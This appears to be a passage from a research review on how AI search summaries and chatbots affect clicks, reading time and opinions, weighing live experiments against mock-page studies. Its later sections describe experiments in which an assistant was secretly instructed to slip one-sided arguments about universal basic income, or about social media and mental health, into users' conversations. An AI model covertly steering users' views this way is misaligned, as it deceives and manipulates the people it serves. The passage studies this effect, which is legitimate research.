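The AI Mode results are much weaker evidence, because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or got around it, some by installing another extension that forces Google to show plain web results. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but the people who kept using AI Mode for two weeks were probably those who minded it least. Even they rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did, so the drop among everyone assigned to AI Mode may have been larger.

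Those who stayed also clicked through to fewer websites, 0.36 per search compared with 0.53 in the control group. It is hard to say how much of this difference AI Mode caused, because people who like visiting websites may have been more likely to leave, so the remaining participants might have clicked less on an ordinary page too.

### Why Pew's click gap is not the causal effect

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found a similar pattern in browsing records from March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

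That gap doesn't measure the summaries' effect, because Google doesn't show them at random. They were more common for questions, and they appeared for 53% of searches of ten words or more but only 8% of those with one or two words. Someone who types "facebook" wants a website and will probably click through to it regardless of what else is on the page, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a cup may find the answer in the preview of the first result without needing to click.

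The statistical model in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* adjusts for the form of the search and for each person's habits, but not for what the person wanted. Pew had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced a summary, so it will have misclassified some of the pages people saw. Random mistakes of this kind would make the gap look smaller than it was.

The experiment makes it possible to see how misleading an observational comparison would be. The April draft of Agarwal and Sen's paper, whose figures differ slightly from the revision, gives the average number of outside clicks for both kinds of search:

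| | Overviews visible | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that triggered an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

A researcher with only browsing records would see the "visible" column and compare 0.38 with 0.63. The causal effect is the difference between 0.38 and 0.61. Both differences are roughly a quarter of a click, because the two kinds of search get almost the same number of clicks without Overviews.

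Pew's gap may therefore be close to the causal effect, but any match would be partly luck and may not last. Search Engine Journal (2026) reported that, among the brand-name searches tracked by the company DemandSphere, the share with an Overview rose from 26% on 1 September 2026 to 82% on 29 September. People who search for a brand usually want its website. If searches like these now get Overviews, the observed gap could shrink even if the effect of an Overview on any given search hasn't changed. The 41% share from early 2026 is probably out of date too.

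The two studies' results for links inside the summaries are closer than they look, because Pew reports a share of visits and Agarwal and Sen report a share of clicks. Agarwal and Sen found that these links drew about 8% of clicks. Pew found that people clicked one on 1% of visits to pages with a summary and clicked some link on about 9%, so links in the summary received roughly one click in nine.

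### How much attention summaries get

The fall in clicks shows that real users pay some attention to Overviews, but not how much of the text they read. Eye tracking measures reading more closely, though so far only in a laboratory. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) had 36 people in Melbourne complete ten search tasks on imitation Google pages. For each task, participants read a short scenario, such as wondering how much the average American gives to charity, and then clicked a link that ran a prepared search.

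Participants looked at each results page for about 46 seconds on average, including 27 seconds on the Overview and 15 on the ordinary results. They spent 170 milliseconds per word on the Overview and about 100 per word on the first result. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 milliseconds a word, the average participant had time to read around two thirds of the Overview.

People are in more of a hurry when they search for their own purposes. Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* (2026) analyses records of real US searches from February and March 2026. In searches for information, half of the users were still active after 18 seconds on pages with an AI Overview, compared with just over six seconds on pages without one. The searches that produced an Overview were of a different kind from those that didn't, so the Overview may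 not have caused the whole difference. The users also came from the audience of a marketing tool.

On Xu and colleagues' mock page, the equivalent time was about 70 seconds, nearly four times as long. If people in both settings spent 60% of their time on the summary, as in the eye-tracking study, those on the mock page would have 42 seconds for it, more than enough to read all 100 words. People who spent 18 seconds on a page would have 11 seconds for the summary, enough for about 43 words. Pew's typical summary had 67 words, so they would often leave part of it unread.

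This crude calculation suggests that paying people and telling them to browse a page considerably increases how much they read. An earlier usability study, described in Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, is consistent with this. The median participant scrolled through only 30% of the Overview. The study was small, and one of the two people who ran it also wrote the analysis of the 846,000 searches, so it is not entirely independent evidence.

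In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, more than 87% of Overviews appeared at the top of the page, and hiding those raised outside clicks by 88%. Hiding Overviews lower down had no measurable effect. On the mock page, by contrast, summaries in the middle still shifted attitudes, perhaps because paid participants read further down. But Google chose the positions on the live pages, so searches with a lower Overview may differ in other ways.

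Less reading doesn't necessarily mean proportionally less influence. Someone who wants to know whether raw milk is safe may read the first sentence, believe it and leave. If the slant is in that sentence, the unread part hardly matters. But a person with a real question may care more about the answer than a study participant paid a dollar, and may look harder for mistakes.

Researchers could measure the inflation by varying the instructions on a mock page. One group would get the usual instructions to browse the page, while another would look for something specific in the results, such as the name of a health agency, so that the summary was incidental to the task. If the summary influenced the second group much less, the usual instructions would account for much of the measured effect.

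The mock page may understate the influence of summaries in one respect, because its links don't work. On live pages, Overviews increased the share of searches without an outside click by 19 percentage points. Some of those lost visits would have been to pages that disagreed with the summary.

In the April draft, hiding Overviews raised clicks nearly twice as much among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools as among those who were less comfortable. The effect was also larger among people over 37. Trust in AI information, also measured beforehand, made no reliable difference.

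### Reordering feeds on X

The closest live experiment to measure opinions rather than clicks altered a social media feed. Piccardi and colleagues, who published the study in *Science* in 2025, recruited 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans who used X. Each person took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. A browser extension only observed for the first three days, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for the next seven.

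The researchers wanted to know whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. They had a language model check each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, which reduced exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which increased exposure by 23%. The researchers took these posts from other participants' feeds because they couldn't access all of X's posts.

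The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. The margin of error around each difference almost includes zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which is reassuring.

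If ratings had a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, which is common on this scale, the shifts were about 0.1 SD. That is less than half the shift from a single slanted summary on the mock search page, even though this treatment lasted a week. But feelings about the other party are probably much firmer than opinions about raw milk, so we can't infer much from this comparison about which method produces inflated estimates.

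The extension also inserted short surveys into the feed. Seeing fewer hostile posts reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100, and seeing more raised it by the same amount, but neither change was detectable in the final survey. Participants answered around 13 questions about the other party in their feeds, which could have made the study's subject obvious. However, about three quarters said the extension had not affected their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. The final survey, taken outside X, also showed a shift in the same direction as the in-feed surveys.

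Some of the same researchers had already tested the downranking on a fixed feed in a laboratory, where it also improved feelings towards the other party. This is a rare case of an experiment on an artificial feed correctly predicting the direction of an effect on a live one, although both experiments changed how often people saw certain posts, not how the posts were worded.

The result may not extend to other changes or other platforms. Piccardi and colleagues note that large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no effect on polarisation from showing posts in chronological order. They think such broad changes are less likely to work than changes aimed at hostile posts. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warn that what holds for Facebook may not hold for TikTok, or for X a few years later. Their commentary is quoted in Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment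 shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*.

### What extensions cannot do

Both experiments ran in desktop browsers. Extensions can't alter the Google or X app on a phone, which also affects who takes part. On one of the recruitment sites Piccardi and colleagues used, 4,293 people started the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others had unsupported devices or browsers. An Overview can fill most of a phone screen, so it may influence people differently there. In the small usability study, 19% of people searching on phones clicked a source in an Overview, compared with 7% on desktops.

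An extension also changes the page only for its user, while the rest of the platform stays the same. If Google removed Overviews for everyone, publishers would get more visitors and might write different articles, and Google might put something else at the top of the page. If X buried hostile posts for everyone, people might stop writing them. An experiment with a thousand users can't detect such effects. Condom-Tibau and colleagues see an alternative in open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can run their own feeds and moderation services, but such networks wouldn't help anyone studying Google.

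The most serious limit for research on slant is ethical. An extension that can delete an Overview could also rewrite it, but the rewritten version could give one-sided advice to a parent about to decide whether to give a child raw milk, and a debriefing two weeks later might come too late. Deleting the Overview is less risky because it leaves people with the ordinary results, which many of them used for years. Mock pages are also less risky because participants know they are in a study and probably have no decision to make that day.

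No published live-page experiment appears to have measured whether people adopt the views in AI Overviews. The registered plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) lists clicks, scrolling, time and opinions of the search experience, but not opinions on the subjects people searched for. In another study, described on the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University consent page *Join the study*, participants use an extension for ten days that may alter Google Search. The researchers survey them on how they perceive services such as Google and ChatGPT, but do not seem to have published results.

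Adding a few attitude questions to an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's would not be enough to detect an effect on opinions. Their participants made about 98 searches each in two weeks, and those in the control group saw around 40 Overviews each, on whatever subjects they looked up. Suppose that one participant in ten saw an Overview on a subject in the survey, and that it moved that person's opinion by 0.25 SD. The effect of assignment would be 0.025 SD, and detecting it would take about 25,000 people in each group, or more if the Overviews did not all lean the same way.

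As a compromise, researchers could ask participants to research a low-stakes subject on the real Google while an extension replaces the Overview with one of two accurate summaries that differ in emphasis. The other results would be real, the links would work, and the researchers could debrief everyone within minutes. Participants would still be searching because they were asked to, so the experiment would not show how much attention they give to an Overview when nobody is paying them.

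## One session against repeated exposure

Even that experiment would show each person one slanted summary and question them within minutes. The usual design in this field is single-session dosing, in which researchers give the whole treatment in one sitting and measure the outcome immediately. Xu and colleagues asked about raw milk as soon as people left the search page. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports another single-session experiment, in which participants read AI answers prepared in advance. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the shifts last, or whether repeatedly seeing similar answers would gradually change even firm beliefs.

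A single session may overstate the influence of AI text in ordinary life, because the effect may fade within days and because the researchers paid participants for their attention. It may also understate that influence, because people who use Google every day see many summaries, and the small effects of a slant might add up.

### How quickly the effect fades

Most of the evidence on how effects fade comes from studies of chatbots. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about 15% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

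Other effects fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. They felt warmer towards Republicans afterwards, but most of the change had faded a week later. The researchers had expected this, because people form their feelings about the other party over years and the media presumably reinforce them every day.

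*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports changes that were still present after about two weeks. Only 47 people, with an average age under 23, completed that follow-up. In such a small sample, only a large difference can be statistically significant, so the change measured at follow-up is probably larger than the true one.

Nobody knows how quickly the effect of Xu and colleagues' search summaries faded. If it faded at the same rate as the effect of the GPT-4o conversations, an initial effect of a quarter of an SD would shrink to about 0.10 SD after a month. It might well have faded faster, since reading 100 words takes less thought than arguing with a chatbot for nine minutes.

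Fading matters less when people act immediately. Someone who buys a camera right after reading a digest of its reviews decides before the effect can wear off. An opinion measured within minutes is a much poorer guide to a vote several weeks away.

How much repeated exposure adds depends on the gaps between exposures. Suppose that each exposure moves opinion by *x*, and that a share *d* of any existing shift survives until the next one. After many exposures, the shift just after the latest one approaches:

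x + xd + xd² + … = x ÷ (1 − d)

If *x* is 0.25 SD and 40% of the shift remains after a month, monthly summaries would eventually produce a shift that peaks at 0.42 SD after each summary and falls to 0.17 SD before the next. If the summaries were so far apart that only 15% remained, the peak would be 0.29 SD, hardly more than the 0.25 SD from a single exposure. With weekly summaries and 40% still remaining after a month, the peak would be 1.3 SD. A weekly paragraph about raw milk is very unlikely to have that large an effect. Later exposures must therefore add less than the first, and the formula needs to account for this.

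### Three exposures in a row

Epstein, Newland and Tang tested repetition directly in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*. In their search experiment, participants used Kadoodle to look up Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Some searched once and others three times, and the ranking always favoured the same candidate. Among those who searched three times, Vote Manipulation Power rose from 14.3% after the first search to 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third.

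These percentages are based on small numbers of people. The slanted groups that searched three times contained 176 people, and the published statistics imply that 84 of them supported the favoured candidate at the start. That number rose by 12 after the first search, five after the second and two after the third, reaching 103.

The people who searched only once provide a better test of repetition, because the software randomly assigned participants to one search or three. VMP was 11.5% after one search and 22.6% after three. Epstein and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but their test wrongly treats VMP as a share of all participants. Measured as a share of participants, the gain was about 6.3 percentage points after one search and 10.8 after three. The difference of 4.5 points has a standard error of roughly 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance. On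 the 11-point preference scale, people moved towards the favoured candidate by almost the same amount, 0.62 points after one search and 0.60 after three.

The same paper also tested three rounds on a mock Twitter feed and three on a mock Alexa. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, 536 participants used all three simulators one after another, in random order. They searched Kadoodle for up to five minutes, heard one answer from the mock Alexa, and scrolled through 30 tweets. One tweet was an alert accusing a candidate of spending taxpayers' money on a holiday in Mexico. VMP rose from 42.4% after the first platform to 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after the third.

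The preference scale makes it easier to compare the first exposure with the later ones:

| Experiment | Shift after one exposure | After two | After three | First exposure's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, three times | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Twitter, three times | 1.83 | 2.31 | 2.64 | 69% |
| Alexa, three times | 2.08 | 2.81 | 3.18 | 65% |
| Three different platforms | 1.40 | 1.91 | 2.27 | 62% |

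The total effect grew with each exposure, but the first of the three accounted for about two thirds of it. Epstein and colleagues call the effect additive, though the first exposure would account for only one third if each had added the same amount. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect. The statistics imply that 92% of participants supported the favoured candidate by the third round with Alexa, which left few people to win over.

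The repeated questioning could also have affected the shifts. Only the search experiment had a group that answered the questions just once after exposure. That group moved at least as far on the preference scale as the people questioned repeatedly, so there is no sign that the extra questions inflated the search result. The Twitter and Alexa experiments, which found far larger shifts, had no such group for comparison.

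The search data are also old. Epstein and colleagues collected them on Mechanical Turk in May 2016, before AI summaries existed, but also before bots were a serious worry on that website. The participants knew the candidates well, rating their familiarity with each at about 8 out of 10, whereas the other three experiments used Australian politicians whom almost none of their participants had heard of. The search experiment is therefore the most realistic of the four, and it found by far the smallest shifts. Participants may have been tired by the end, as they spent 307 seconds on the third search compared with 436 on the first.

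The biggest limitation is that the exposures came within minutes of each other. The first effect had no time to fade, so the experiments can't show whether repetition makes up for forgetting. Epstein and colleagues say in both papers that they don't know how long the shifts last or what would happen with longer gaps.

Later exposures also brought new material. Every Twitter alert was different, and 20 of the 30 pages in the second search were new. A person who hears three separate criticisms of a politician has more reason to change their mind than someone who hears one criticism three times. Real AI summaries about raw milk may be much the same each time someone asks. Repetition alone could still have some influence through what psychologists call the truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, even a false one.

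In Wang and Liu's three-query study, opinions softened by an average of 0.76 points on a −3 to +3 scale after the first search and 0.08 after the second, then hardened by 0.03 after the third. They also varied how many of the three result pages favoured the participant's existing view, from none to two, but this made no significant difference to the overall change.

That is weak evidence about repeated persuasion, although it seems to contradict Epstein's results. The average participant started close to the top of the scale, and people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, whatever they read in between. This regression to the mean would produce a drop after the first search and little further drop afterwards. Slanted rankings also had no detectable effect in this study, so there was no detectable influence that could build up over three searches.

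### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured exposure over weeks instead of minutes. They built their own AI assistant, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. Participants could transfer their preferences from the chatbot they already used and choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

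For the first four weeks, the assistant had no hidden instruction about the experiment's main subject, universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Participants earned money for weekly tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the assistant. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of the participants to one of three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant now had a confidential instruction to argue against the user's position on UBI. When a conversation touched on subjects like jobs, taxes or poverty, it was to slip in one or two sentences on UBI, at most once per conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks. At the end, the 632 people in one of those two groups also had a single conversation with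 a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical persuasion experiment.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI to give the assistant a good chance of having an effect. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can be raised naturally in everyday conversations about money and work. They also paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
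|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| On the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| On support for a UBI of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from just under 0 to 0.069 SD. The overt conversation had about ten times the effect. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no significant difference between the groups and no sign that one was developing.

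People in the covert group had chosen to use the assistant, but not to discuss UBI or let anyone persuade them. In that respect, this experiment resembles unchosen exposure much more closely than a paid debate does.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

The assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across it. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the share who had come across UBI to 60% by the end.

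Some mentions of UBI did not argue for the assigned side. Being assigned to the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation that did by 51 percentage points. The effect on the exposed is therefore:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If the effect were small only because the covert arguments rarely reached participants, the estimate would have been close to 0.36 SD. It is about a fifth of that, so the arguments had little effect even when they did reach participants.

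Timing probably explains part of what remains. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, but someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks before the final survey. In an analysis they had not planned, Velez and colleagues looked at the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for UBI within a day of the survey. The effect on the exposed was 0.14 SD in that group, and 0.087 SD with a window of seven days. People's own conversations determined who was in these groups, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one, but it fits what chat studies have found about effects fading.

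The covert arguments were also shorter and came up during conversations about something else. The sentences naming UBI came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Very roughly, the tenfold gap is a factor of two because half the group never received an argument, multiplied by another two for fading and about two and a half for the weaker arguments.

Velez and colleagues can't say how long the effect of the overt conversation lasted. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If 40% of the overt effect survived, the remainder would be 0.14 SD, four times the covert effect.

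Although the experiment lasted eight weeks, people in the covert group had an average of only 1.2 conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. The experiment therefore tested prolonged use of a slanted assistant, but not frequent repetition of its argument.

To test whether more persuasive conversations had a larger effect, the researchers used the conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often each person would give the assistant an opening. The third of the covert group with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because if the effect had been exactly proportional to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, far too little for the experiment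 to detect.

### The social media task and users' reactions

An earlier test on the same platform gave a very different result. In the third week, before the UBI experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For half of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while for the rest it was instructed to give a balanced account.

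The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.168 SD, about five times the effect of being assigned to covert persuasion on UBI. The effect was 0.101 SD three weeks later and stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD over the following weeks. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, it had fallen to 0.03 SD and was no longer detectable. Both instructions were covert, and the main difference was that the slanted material about social media answered the question participants had just raised, while the sentences about UBI were an aside.

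Some users noticed the UBI persuasion. The covert group was 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted it about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

Velez and colleagues argue that a company trying to persuade people covertly could lose customers. That risk would deter a search company less. A person who dislikes one chatbot can easily try another, but avoiding Google's summaries means choosing the "Web" filter after each search or giving up Google.

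### How far the result applies to search summaries

There is good reason to expect less from search summaries too. The covert arguments were about as long as a typical AI Overview (67 words in Pew's records) and moved recipients by only 0.07 SD. Real searchers also spend less time on a results page than paid participants do. The quarter-SD effect that Xu and colleagues found might have been much smaller if they had tested people who were searching for their own reasons and measured the effect a few weeks later.

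A search summary, however, appears when someone has just asked about the subject, and all of its text is about that subject. The social media task is a better comparison in this respect, and its effect of 0.168 SD is not far below the 0.25 SD for search summaries. The match is still imperfect because Velez and colleagues paid people to raise the topic, and the assistant could continue the argument over several messages.

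Rarity also affects search, but at an earlier step, because a summary about immigration reaches only people who search for that topic, and most people seldom do. On Velez and colleagues' platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment who could see AI Overviews saw about 40 in two weeks. If 0.3% of those Overviews were about immigration, the average participant would see one about every four months. Most of its effect would probably be gone before the next one appeared.

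For a single political issue, then, seeing one summary at a time may be fairly realistic, and measuring opinions within minutes probably overstates the summary's lasting influence. But exposure varies widely around the average. A pregnant woman might search for food safety advice 20 times in a month, and a voter might look up every measure on the ballot in one evening. In both cases the searches are close together, and a decision may follow soon afterwards.

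Repetition would also matter more if the slant covered more than one issue. Summaries that consistently favoured one party or one company's products could reach the same person many times on different subjects. Velez and colleagues point out that a broader slant in a chatbot would give outside auditors more chances to detect it. None of the repeated-exposure experiments tested a slant across many subjects.

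### Designs that would measure the dose

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful template, although it is about attachment to chatbots and not persuasion. The researchers made five versions of a language model, from cold and formal to very warm, by adjusting its internal activity by different amounts. In the study, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation and returned a month later.

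In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, people became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness increased more steeply with the warmer versions. A single-session study would have overstated the lasting appeal of the warm versions and missed the growing attachment. People also liked moderately warm versions better than very warm ones.

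A similar experiment on search summaries could have people use a mock search page for a few minutes a day over two weeks. Most searches would be about ordinary things like recipes and train times. The researchers would randomly assign each person to see a slanted summary on one subject zero, one, four or eight times. Some people would see the same text each time and others would see new arguments for the same side, which would separate the effect of repetition from the effect of extra information. Another group could see all eight summaries in one sitting, to test whether spreading them out makes a difference.

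Participants would answer the attitude questions only once, so that repeated questioning could not give away the study's purpose. The researchers would randomly assign each person to answer on the last day, a week later or a month later. Comparing these groups would show how quickly the effect fades, and whether it lasts longer after eight exposures than after one.

Such an experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

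people per group = 15.7 ÷ (effect in SDs)²

Detecting an effect of 0.25 SD requires about 250 people per group. If only 0.10 SD remains after a month, detecting it requires 1,570 per group. Comparing summaries that favour opposite sides would double the expected difference and reduce the number needed to about 390. About a fifth of Velez and colleagues' participants missed the final survey, and at that rate researchers would need to start with nearly 500 people per group.

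Researchers would also have to delay the debriefing until after the last survey, because correcting the slant earlier would change what they were trying to measure. This delay rules out health subjects like raw milk. A planning proposal in a distant city would be safer, though people would probably have weaker opinions about it and might be easier to persuade.

The doses of one, four and eight are guesses. To choose realistic ones, researchers need to know how often the same person sees summaries on the same subject and how much time passes between them. Sorting the searches in Agarwal and Sen's records by subject would be an easy first step.
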